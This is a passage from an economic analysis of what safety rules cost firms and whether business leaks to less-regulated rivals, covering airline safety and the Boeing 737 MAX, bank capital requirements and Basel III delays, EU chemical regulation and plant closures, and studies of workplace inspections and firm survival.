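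Savage's main explanation is that passengers cannot tell which airlines are safer. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, and even specialists struggle to predict how much a given amount of training or maintenance will reduce risk. An airline that spent more on safety could not easily persuade passengers to pay for it, so airlines compete on timetables and frequent-flier points. Advertising safety may also remind people that planes crash. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes an Airbus advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's. Many airlines objected, and Airbus withdrew the advertisement.

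If customers cannot recognise safety, why don't airlines cut it to nothing? In Savage's model, an airline's expected safety cost per flight is

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

where S is the probability that the flight does not crash, e(S) is the cost of achieving that level of safety, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. Cutting prevention saves money only until the expected cost of crashes rises by more than the saving. Even a wholly selfish airline with ignorant customers would stop there.

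Suppose a crash costs the airline $500 million and a safety measure lowers the chance of one by 1 in 100 million per flight. The measure is then worth $5 per flight to the airline. If the full harm to everyone is $1 billion, it is worth $10 per flight to society. The airline will buy the measure at $4 per flight but skip it at $7. Liability closes this gap by making the airline pay for more of the harm, and regulation closes it by requiring a minimum level of safety.

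Savage thinks most airlines stay above the selfish minimum, possibly because passengers can at least recognise a notoriously bad airline. Safety varies much more between countries than within them. In 2000–2007 the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 800,000 on those from the least safe group of developing countries.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

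Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's best-selling jet. The MAX was the twelfth variant of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA approved it in March 2017 with an amended certificate. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

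Using an amended certificate was legal and common, but the committee's Democratic majority found worse faults in its final report. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the majority found that Boeing had sped up development, that employees throughout the programme felt schedule pressure, and that the company had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. The majority also judged the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient", as quoted in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, but Boeing later settled with the Justice Department over criminal fraud during the certification, which makes the central charge hard to dismiss.

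Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. Boeing's results for that year are the cleanest measure of what the crashes cost the company, because the pandemic had not yet reduced air travel. Revenue fell 24%, according to CNN's *Boeing Reports First Annual Loss In 22 Years, Amid 737 Max Crisis*, and a profit of $10.5 billion in 2018 became a loss of $636 million. In January 2020, before the pandemic had affected most airlines, Fortune (2020) put past and expected costs at $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of stopping and restarting production. AviTrader's *Massive 787 Dreamliner charge sees Boeing posts third consecutive heavy annual loss* (2022) later put the cost at $21 billion, twice Boeing's 2018 profit.

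Little of this was a legal penalty. The settlement cost $744 million, according to The Daily World's *Boeing suffers huge $11.9 billion loss in 2020*, of which $500 million went to the victims' families. Most of the damage came from the grounding, which stopped Boeing from delivering its planes. Grounding also hurt McDonnell Douglas, then a Boeing rival. The company lost about 10% of its market value in the four days after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, and a further 10% when the FAA grounded the model. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989 and the FAA did not ground the fleet, the share price barely moved, even though early reports blamed the design. One in three passengers avoided DC-10 flights in the first two weeks after the 1989 crash, but bookings were within 10% of normal by the eighth week.

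Boeing's results after 2019 are harder to interpret because other problems overlapped with the MAX grounding. Its record loss of $11.9 billion in 2020 reflected the grounding, the pandemic and delays to another jet, the 777X. AviTrader counts more than 1,000 cancelled MAX orders, but many airlines needed fewer new planes during the pandemic, and AirInsight notes that late deliveries let customers cancel. The FAA approved the MAX's return to service in November 2020. In 2021 Boeing took 535 more orders than it lost, but manufacturing faults in the 787 halted deliveries of that model and led to a $3.5 billion charge in the last quarter, as Boeing (2022) reported. In January 2024 a panel blew off a new MAX in flight, and the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding production.

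In 2018 Boeing and Airbus each delivered about 800 jets. In the first ten months of 2026, Boeing delivered 524 and Airbus 621 (Catchpole 2026, *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*). Boeing's share of their combined deliveries has fallen from about half to 46%. A shortage of wings was limiting 737 production in 2026, so the gap is a poor measure of how customers feel about the crashes.

Airlines still seem to want Boeing's planes, judging by its orders. Boeing's total backlog rose from $377 billion at the end of 2021 to more than $500 billion in its *2024 Annual Report*, although these totals include military work and are not adjusted for inflation. In October 2026 it took 165 orders, including 140 for the MAX, and had no cancellations. That was its best October since 1997. Airlines have few alternatives. Airbus was also struggling to build enough jets, and needed a record 160 deliveries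 in December to meet its 2026 target of 870, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026).

Cutting corners on the MAX cost Boeing far more than carefully redesigning one software system plausibly would have. But the penalty came only after 346 deaths, and mainly from regulators. The prospect of that penalty had not outweighed the pressure to catch up with Airbus.

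### Caution about AI in the cockpit

Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, to find out whether competition was pushing AI into aircraft too soon. According to Gupta's summary of the report, Hunt found little evidence of this and saw signs of a gentle race to the top. Companies used AI for tasks such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, but kept it out of flight control. Thin profit margins gave airlines a reason to automate, but certification was slow, and regulators had no settled way to test such systems.

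The interviewees may have had reason to describe their industry as careful, and Hunt called some of the findings preliminary. The companies also worked under rules that kept untested flight controls off the market, so their restraint is weak evidence about how AI developers would behave without a similar approval process.

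## What have safety rules cost banks, and where did the business go?

Unlike approval rules for drugs and aircraft, which apply to the product, bank rules apply to the lender, so a borrower can often avoid the cost of the rules by borrowing from a non-bank or from a bank regulated by another country. This makes banking a good industry for studying leakage.

### How a capital requirement works

A bank gets the money it lends from depositors, bondholders and shareholders. It owes depositors and bondholders a fixed amount whatever happens to its loans. It makes no such promise to shareholders, so their money, called equity or capital, absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of loans, $90 of debt and $10 of equity can lose $9 and still repay everyone it owes. With $4 of equity, a loss of $5 would make it insolvent.

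A capital requirement sets a minimum for the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders. The bank lends this capital out like any other money rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. Regulators usually set the minimum as a share of risk-weighted assets, which count safe loans for less than risky ones, but the calculation below uses total assets for simplicity.

Capital requirements rose a great deal after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Large US banks have since more than doubled their capital, adding over $1 trillion, according to *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a staff memo at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank.

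### What one more point of equity costs

Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders because they take more risk. Suppose equity costs a bank 10% a year and debt costs 4%. If the bank replaces debt with equity worth 1% of its assets, it pays 6 percentage points more on that 1%, which raises its overall funding cost by 0.06 percentage points, or 6 basis points. On a $300,000 mortgage, that comes to $180 a year.

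This assumes that shareholders still demand 10% after the bank has become safer. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in an idealised market shareholders would not. The loans are equally risky however the bank funds them, so extra equity spreads the same risk over a larger amount of shareholders' money. Shareholders then accept a lower return, and the total cost of funding stays the same.

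| Equity as a share of assets | Funding cost if shareholders always demand 10% | Return shareholders demand if they adjust fully | Funding cost if they adjust fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.60% | 10% | 4.60% |
| 11% | 4.66% | 9.45% | 4.60% |
| 20% | 5.20% | 7% | 4.60% |

The table leaves out tax. A bank can deduct interest from its taxable profit, but not dividends. At a tax rate of 21%, each dollar of debt at 4% saves the bank 0.84 cents a year in tax, which it loses if it replaces that debt with equity. With full adjustment, one more point of equity costs 0.84 basis points, or about $25 a year on the same mortgage.

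Across the whole industry, an extra $1 trillion of equity costs about $60 billion a year if shareholders never adjust, and about $8 billion if they adjust fully.

### The dispute over bank equity

Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2010) argue in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* that bank equity costs society little. Debt is attractive to banks largely because it is subsidized. Governments tax interest more lightly than profits, and lenders charge banks less because they expect a rescue. A bank that uses more equity loses some of this subsidy and pays more for its funding, but taxpayers save the same amount.

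In *Do Strict Capital Requirements Raise the Cost of Capital?*, Baker and Wurgler (2015) examined whether shareholders accept lower returns from better-capitalised banks. Over about 40 years of US data, shares in these banks were less risky, as the theory predicts, but did not earn lower returns. Baker and Wurgler calculate that raising capital by ten percentage points of risk-weighted assets could roughly double the premium banks pay over Treasury bills.

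*Optimal Bank Capital* (Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano, 2013) produced an estimate in between. Using data on British banks, it estimated that the return shareholders demand falls by 45–90% of what the theory predicts. With the figures used above and the lost tax deduction included, the cost is roughly 1.4 to 4.1 basis points per point of equity.

Past share returns are a noisy measure of what investors demanded, so I wouldn't expect this evidence to settle the question.

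 A cost of a few basis points per point of equity seems the most plausible reading, with the tax-only figure as a lower limit.

### Loan rates and output

In *An Analysis of the Impact of "Substantially Heightened" Capital Requirements on Large Financial Institutions*, Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010) estimated that raising capital requirements by ten percentage points, far more than regulators were considering, would raise loan rates by 25 to 45 basis points in the long run. The low end counts only the lost tax deduction on debt interest, assuming a 7% interest rate and a 35% tax rate. The high end also includes the effect of replacing some short-term bank debt, which investors hold at a low return because it is nearly as convenient as cash.

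The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and regulators that writes international bank standards, estimated a higher figure in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010). Each extra percentage point of capital, it found, raises loan rates by 13 basis points and lowers output by 0.09%. But it assumed that shareholders' returns would not fall and that borrowers would pay the entire cost, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Even so, the Committee judged that the benefit of fewer crises would exceed the cost.

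The reforms' effects were milder than the Committee had assumed. Its 2022 *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* found that banks had become more resilient without considerable harm to lending or to their cost of capital. However, the Committee was evaluating its own reforms, and very low interest rates for most of the period may have made it easier for banks to adjust.

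Raising requirements quickly does more damage. A bank with $10 of equity and $100 of assets that suddenly has to reach 11% can raise another $1 from shareholders or shrink its assets to $91. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, studied the European Banking Authority's 2011 order that a group of banks reach a 9% capital ratio within months. The order covered the largest banks in each country, up to half of the national banking sector, so a bank of a given size could be covered in one country but not in another. Compared with similar banks that were not covered, the affected banks raised their ratios mainly by cutting credit, and companies that depended on them invested less.

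### The cost of compliance

Besides meeting capital rules, banks pay for the staff, software, lawyers and auditors they need to comply with all their other regulations. *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016) used a survey of US community banks to measure their total compliance spending. Compliance made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. As with drug approval, compliance costs can favour large firms even though every firm bears them.

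Comparable figures for the largest banks are scarce. In 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies on their behalf for lighter rules, reported that the hours their employees spent on compliance had risen 61% since 2016, while total working hours had risen 20%. Both surveys include consumer protection and anti-money-laundering rules, which have little to do with preventing bank failures.

### Mortgages moved to non-banks

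Kashyap and colleagues warned that even a small increase in banks' costs could push business elsewhere, because borrowers shop around for loans. The American mortgage market is the best-studied example. Shadow banks, which take no deposits and escape most bank rules, nearly doubled their share of new home loans there between 2007 and 2015.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to work out how much of this growth came from regulation. They used difference-in-differences to compare local markets where banks were more or less exposed to four changes:

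- Regulators raised capital requirements.
- Regulators made it expensive for banks to hold mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect payments on a loan.
- The government and investors sued banks over mortgages from before the crisis.
- Congress closed a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and moved its lenders to a stricter one.

In all four comparisons, banks lent less where they were more exposed, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

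These comparisons show that regulation moved business, but not how much of the national trend it explains. Using a model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology such as online applications. The 60% is less certain than the local results because they inferred the burden on banks from prices and market shares, so it may include other reasons for banks' retreat. It also includes the effect of lawsuits, which are not safety rules in the usual sense.

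The pattern extends to business loans. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studied large US corporate loans shared by several lenders. When unexpected details of the new American rules left some banks short of capital, those banks kept less of each loan and non-banks bought more. The study compared lenders that served the same borrower at the same time, so a fall in that borrower's demand for credit cannot explain the result.

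A safety rule keeps some of its benefit even when lending moves to shadow banks. Shadow banks take no insured deposits, so no deposit insurer would have to pay if they failed. But they sell most of their mortgages to government-backed buyers and borrow from ordinary banks to fund new ones, so some of the risk returns to taxpayers and the banking system.

The Fed now treats the movement of business to non-banks as a reason to loosen its rules. Aiken and colleagues write that excessive requirements for mortgage lending and servicing "may have accelerated migration" to non-banks, though they don't estimate by how much. Their proposal would stop deducting servicing rights from banks' capital. That deduction was one of the changes Buchak and colleagues studied.

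### British lending moved to foreign branches

Researchers can measure leakage more precisely in Britain because its regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time. These requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches, which are legally part of the parent company and follow its home country's capital rules. A foreign bank's London branch could therefore compete for the same customers under different rules.

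Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied both groups using data from 1998 to 2007. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the bank's loan growth fell by roughly 6 to 8 points. This is close to what the arithmetic above predicts for a bank that shrinks instead of raising equity. They then matched each foreign branch with regulated banks that lent to the same parts of the economy. Branches lent more when those competitors' requirements rose, replacing about a third of the lost lending.

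The main threat to this result is that the regulator may have raised requirements at banks whose loans were already going bad, where lending would have fallen anyway. Aiyar and colleagues argue that supervisors in those years based their decisions largely on banks' management and internal controls, which makes this less likely. Lending by branches offset only a third of the reduction, though borrowers may also have turned to lenders outside the study. The regulated banks still lost the business that went to the branches.

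### The final Basel rules in late 2026

Governments have tried to limit this kind of leakage since 1988 by agreeing on common capital standards through the Basel Committee. Each country must write the standards into its own law, and adoption of the last part of Basel III, the set agreed after the crisis, has been slow. The most contested piece covers market risk, the risk that the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank trades will lose value. Committee members first promised to apply it by January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic.

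| | Most of the final rules | Market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 | Due in January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 |
| UK | Due in January 2027 | Standard formula due in 2027, banks' own models in 2028 |
| US | Final vote due in December 2026 | Part of the same package |

According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the Commission postponed the EU's market-risk rules by a year in 2024 because the United States had not made clear when or how it would act, and by another year in 2025 because other countries were still making too little progress. It then had no legal power left to change the start date.

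In June 2026 the Commission gave its banks another form of relief from risk capital rules, which still formally start in January 2027. A bank whose capital requirement would rise under them can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase, so the rules will require little extra capital before 2030. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) described the measure as a three-year delay. The Commission also softened individual provisions to match other countries. For example, a test of banks' own risk models will serve only for monitoring, because some other regulators had already made it non-binding. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object.

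Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also announced a delay in January 2025. It moved the start of the final Basel rules from 2026 to 2027, citing the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty over when America would implement the rules.

The American delay had mostly domestic causes. In 2023 regulators proposed rules that would have raised requirements for the affected banks by 16%, and the industry campaigned hard against them. A 2024 revision lowered the increase to 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither version took effect. In March 2026 the regulators proposed a new package. Aiken and colleagues estimate that this package and changes to the Fed's stress tests would together cut requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for mid-sized ones and 7.8%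 for banks with less than $100 billion in assets.

*Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026) reported on December 1 that the Fed's head of supervision expected a final vote by the end of the year. The Fed set the vote for December 10, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter.

The American package is now putting pressure on the EU to make its concessions permanent. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission would begin work on new market-risk rules later in the year to keep its banks level with American ones. Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that those rules were still unfinished in early December.

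Regulators in Europe relaxed or postponed rules because a competitor had not adopted them, which in that respect resembles a race to the bottom. But the effect has been limited. Canada and Japan applied the market-risk rules without waiting for America. The EU went ahead with all the other Basel III standards, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, and held back only in trading, where banks can easily serve customers across borders. The American cuts are small next to the earlier increases. A 4.8% cut would lower a 10% requirement to about 9.5%, which by the earlier calculation saves a bank around 3 basis points at most. Large American banks hold more than twice the capital they had before the crisis.

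## What have safety rules cost chemical makers, and did production move abroad?

Some chemical rules apply to the product wherever companies make it, as drug approval does. Others apply to the plant, so a company can avoid them by producing in another country. Because companies ship many chemicals around the world, critics of strict rules have long predicted that production would move abroad.

### What the rules require

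The main European product law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). According to EUbusiness, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and manage its risks. The deadline for registering existing chemicals was May 2018. Companies must supply toxicity data to register a chemical, and larger volumes require more tests. Regulators can then ask for further evidence, and can require permission for the most dangerous uses or ban them.

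In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Since 2016, the agency has had to rule on the chemical's risks before production can begin. Unlike REACH, the American law does not require a standard set of toxicity tests with each notice.

The EU's Seveso rules, named after an Italian town where a 1976 accident released dioxin, require plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to prepare safety reports and emergency plans. Other laws limit emissions and protect workers, and many companies belong to Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme.

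### The total bill in Europe

*Cumulative Cost Assessment for the EU Chemical Industry* (Maroulis, de Kettenis and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, added up the direct costs of the main EU laws to chemical companies from 2004 to 2014. These came to about €9.5 billion a year, or 2% of turnover, 12% of value added (roughly, sales minus bought-in materials and services) and 30% of gross operating surplus (a rough measure of profit).

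These percentages all describe the same cost. The 2% figure is the one to compare with the 5% rise in unit cost in the two-firm example. The 30% figure shows how much is at stake for a company that cannot raise its prices to cover the cost.

Limits on emissions and industrial processes made up 33% of the cost, chemicals laws such as REACH 29%, and workers' safety rules 24%. Energy laws, mostly taxes rather than safety oversight, made up another 9%. The emissions, process and workers' safety rules govern how plants operate, so more than half of the total came from rules that a plant outside Europe does not have to follow.

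The cost of REACH is closer to one that European and foreign companies share, because importers have to register chemicals too. But European companies must register even the chemicals they export, while most imported finished goods need no registration. Enforcement is also imperfect. Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*, reported that the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, wanted to address an "uneven playing field" and catch more illegal products at the border.

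The €9.5 billion is a rough estimate. Maroulis and colleagues collected detailed figures from 31 companies, adjusted them using a survey of 90, and scaled them up to the industry. They assumed that every company obeyed every rule, which makes the total too high, but they left out higher prices from suppliers and sales lost when companies withdrew products. They did not assess the benefits of the rules.

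Cefic, the industry's European trade body, stressed that the cost had doubled in ten years, Food Packaging Forum reported. That trend is based on companies' memories of their past spending. Official statistics on environmental spending, which cover part of the cost, show a fall between 2004 and 2007. Maroulis and colleagues also expected the cost of REACH to drop after the 2018 deadline.

### How the forecasts for REACH turned out

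Before REACH became law, the consultancy Arthur D. Little estimated its effects on German industry. In the worst case, Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs and over 20% of production, according to *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* by ChemSec, a campaign group for safer chemicals. In 2003, the Commission forecast direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years, or 0.04% of the industry's annual sales.

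Nothing like the worst case happened, and German unemployment fell while companies were registering their chemicals. But the European Commission found in its 2018 review that costs had been higher than it had anticipated, especially for the first registration deadline. It still judged them justified by potential benefits of around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years.

That benefit figure is largely a forecast. In 2003, the European Commission had already predicted €50 billion in health benefits. In an annex to the review, it acknowledged that the effects are hard to quantify, partly because illnesses can take years to appear and nobody knows what would have happened without the law.

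### What a new pesticide costs

Pesticide makers bore the heaviest costs in Maroulis and colleagues' study, at 23.2% of value added, compared with 2.7% for plastics. Pesticides, like drugs, need approval before they can be sold. Fertilizer Daily's *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (2026) reports that a new product takes an average of 11.4 years and $307 million to bring to market. CropLife International, the pesticide makers' trade body, commissioned the study behind this estimate. The $307 million includes the cost of discovering the chemical and testing whether it works, so only part of it pays for safety oversight.

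Development has become shorter, although the article's headline blames regulation for lengthening it. *Getting new pesticides to market still a long and expensive process*, from Food Industry Network, puts development time at 12.3 years in 2014–19. CropLife Latin America puts the cost at $152 million in 1995, and US consumer prices had nearly doubled by the early 2020s. If the cost figures are not adjusted for inflation, the long-run rise is mostly inflation and the real cost has barely changed. Regulation may still have become more expensive while discovery became cheaper. Fertilizer Daily links the largest recent increases to regulators' demands for more data.

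### Lost productivity

A company's spending on compliance does not include the output it loses when a rule makes its plant less efficient. The US Clean Air Act gave researchers a way to measure that loss. Under the act, the government identifies counties where the air exceeds the limit for a pollutant. Plants in those counties that emit the pollutant face stricter rules than similar plants elsewhere.

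*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) used nearly 1.2 million observations of plants in all kinds of manufacturing from 1972 to 1993. It found that stricter environmental rules caused surviving polluting plants to produce about 2.6% less from the same inputs.

This figure probably understates the loss. A plant that raises its prices to cover the cost of a rule can look more productive than it is when output is measured by sales. The plants hurt most may also have closed and dropped out of the data. In a 2011 version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues corrected for both problems and estimated a loss of 4.8%, or $24.4 billion a year in 2009 dollars. Productivity appeared to rise under carbon monoxide limits, however, mainly at oil refineries.

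The 4.8% loss is close to the 5% cost in the two-firm example, and it fell on some plants but not on their competitors in cleaner counties. It covers only the cost to manufacturers, not the cost to society as a whole, because it excludes the benefits of cleaner air.

### Did production flee strict rules?

The pollution haven hypothesis is that industry will move to places with lax environmental rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found some support for it. In the short run, strict rules can measurably hurt a country's trade, cost jobs, lower productivity and push plants elsewhere, particularly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects are small relative to general trends in production.

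Many chemical makers belong to those vulnerable industries, so an average for all manufacturing could hide losses among them. But plant owners also consider energy and raw material prices, local workers' skills and distance to customers. Saving 2% of turnover would rarely justify abandoning a working plant, though it could influence where a company builds the next one.

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that strict rules could make companies more competitive. He held that a well-designed rule prompts a company to find less wasteful methods, and that the savings can exceed the cost of complying. One objection is that a company would adopt profitable methods without being forced to. Porter replied that managers have limited time and information and overlook many such opportunities.

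Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review supports only part of Porter's hypothesis. Environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but the gains do not appear to cover the companies' costs of complying. The refineries in Greenstone and colleagues' study may be an exception.

More recent evidence from Europe's carbon market is more favourable to Porter. Since 2005, power stations and large factories in the EU have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, a 2021 OECD chapter, reports that the system cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and that its effects on companies' economic performance were either positive or too small to detect. However, governments gave away most of the permits in those years, and prices were low for much of the time. This is better evidence that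 governments can design a rule to protect competitiveness than that strict rules pay for themselves.

### Why European plants are closing

Between January 2022 and early December 2025, companies announced the closure of European plants able to make 37 million tonnes of chemicals a year, about 9% of the continent's capacity. The count comes from Cefic's *European chemical closures and investments radar 2022-2025* (2025), which the consultancy Roland Berger compiled. The report also recorded the main reason companies gave in each of 160 announcements: energy costs in 49%, weak demand in 19%, overcapacity in 9% and regulation in 8%.

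These shares are an imprecise measure of causes, because companies choose their public explanations with governments in mind. Some energy costs also come from carbon prices and energy taxes. But Cefic campaigns for lighter regulation, so a study it paid for is unlikely to understate regulation's role.

We can also check whether the parts of the industry with the highest regulatory costs closed the most capacity. The table combines Cefic's figures with those of Maroulis and colleagues, matching their categories as closely as possible.

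| Part of the industry | Cost of EU rules, 2004–14 (share of value added) | Capacity due to close, announced 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Petrochemicals | 11.3% | 14% |
| Basic inorganic chemicals | 12.1% | 8% |
| Plastics | 2.7% | 6% |
| Specialty chemicals | 16.7% | 4% |

Specialty chemicals had the highest regulatory costs and lost the smallest share of capacity. That is hard to explain if regulation was the main cause of the lost capacity. However, four categories are too few to be conclusive, and specialty makers may find it easier to pass costs on to customers.

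Energy prices explain more of the move abroad than safety rules do. In September 2026 the chemical company INEOS announced it would idle its three plants in Hull, England. INEOS said European gas cost 12 times as much as American gas, in a statement carried in Chemical Online's *INEOS Idles Europe's Last World-Scale Acetyls Plant*. The Hull plants use gas both as fuel and as a raw material.

Chinese expansion has added to the pressure. China makes 42% of the world's chemicals and will supply 86% of new capacity, according to a Deloitte partner quoted in *欧洲化工供给持续收缩，国内行业迎来替代机遇* (胥, 2026). Plants outside the EU are closing too. Deloitte's *Reshaping chemical supply chains* reports that closure announcements worldwide nearly doubled in 2025. Half were for steam crackers, which turn oil and gas products into basic chemicals, and these were split about evenly between Europe and the Asia-Pacific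 region.

Regulation may matter more in decisions not to build plants than in decisions to close them, and a count of closures leaves out plants that were never built. Confirmed investment in new European chemical capacity fell from €7.6 billion in 2022 to €1.5 billion in 2025. Cefic's study gives reasons for the investments that went ahead, but doesn't explain why others did not.

### The EU's retreat from stricter rules

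The Commission had planned since 2020 to revise REACH. Its scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025, and the Commission dropped the plan in April 2026, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported. Roswall said the industry needed certainty, according to Ranger, and the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. Campaigners blamed lobbying, counting 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society groups, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. REACH's existing requirements remain in force.

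The European Commission has proposed letting some pesticide approvals run indefinitely, which could loosen the rules. Environmental groups and researchers have criticised the proposal. Sandin (2026) reported in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* that Members of the European Parliament struggled to agree on a compromise and postponed a key vote in November 2026.

In November 2026 EU ministers approved a law that simplifies labels for chemicals, cosmetics and fertilisers and delays revised chemical labelling rules from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The Commission expected its proposals to save the industry at least €363 million a year, according to Europalov. That is less than 4% of the annual cost that Maroulis and colleagues estimated, and less than 0.1% of turnover, so the saving is unlikely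 to keep many plants open while gas remains so expensive.

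## Do safer firms lose market share?

Plant closures and lending totals describe whole industries, where many things change at once. To find out whether a careful firm loses business to a careless one, researchers have to compare firms in the same market. The best comparisons use differences in safety that the firms did not choose.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen companies in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement appeared to last at least five years.

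An inspected company has to fix hazards that its competitors can ignore until their own inspections, so it bears the cost nearly alone. If such costs drove customers away, the inspected companies should have shrunk. Levine (2012) gave the estimates below in testimony to Congress under the same title. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data.

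| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the study could have missed a sizeable loss of sales. In the two-firm example, the firm that pays a 5% safety cost on its own loses 5.6% of its revenue, which is well inside the interval. The employment estimates are more precise and make a job loss of more than 0.5% unlikely. But employment is an imperfect substitute for sales, because a factory that slows its machines for safety may sell less without cutting jobs.

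Inspections did not seem to put companies out of business either. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed (about 18), compared with 5.6% of the others (about 23). With so few closures, a rough calculation suggests that inspections could have caused nearly two extra closures per 100 companies without the study detecting it.

Levine and colleagues examined the companies' finances but not their spending on repairs, so we don't know how large a cost the companies absorbed. The savings were modest. Injury claims averaged about $25,000 a year per company, so a 26% cut saves around $6,600, or 0.3% of payroll. Levine argues that the true saving is several times larger because injuries also stop production, but that estimate relies on a survey of executives.

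Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but a Department of Labor review rated its evidence only "moderate" because the researchers did not know which companies had been in the draw for inspections and had to build a comparison group by matching. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely. Some of the matched companies may also have competed with the inspected ones, but this would exaggerate any loss of business rather than hide it.

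### A contrary result from Oregon

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that the safer ones were less likely to survive. *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (Rosbach, 2020), a university press release, reports that organisations whose workers had claimed for disabling injuries lasted up to 56% longer than those with no claims. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, claims were associated with better survival until they reached about $9 million a quarter, a level almost no company would reach. Among those with fewer than 30 employees, claims were associated with little or no improvement in survival.

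Anthony Veltri, one of Pagell's co-authors, argued in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail* (2019) that unsafe companies avoid burdensome costs and get more done. He may be right, but as Rosbach notes, the data cannot show why claims and survival go together. Claims measure injuries, not spending on safety. A company with many orders works its staff harder and has more accidents, but is also less likely to close. A company that stays open longer also has more time to record a claim, unless the analysis corrects for this. California's agency avoided both problems by randomly choosing which companies to inspect, so its inspections are better evidence about cause and effect.

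The two findings can also both be right. An inspector makes a company fix specific violations, such as an unguarded machine. Pagell and colleagues compared companies that had some injuries with companies that had none, and preventing the last few injuries probably costs far more than preventing the first few. A moderate improvement in safety could then cost almost nothing, even if preventing every injury made a company less competitive.

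### Banks with more capital

Berger and Bouwman (2011), in *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?*, studied how capital affected American banks' survival and market share over about 25 years. Small banks with more capital survived more often and gained market share, both in crises and in normal times. For medium and large banks, capital helped mainly during banking crises.

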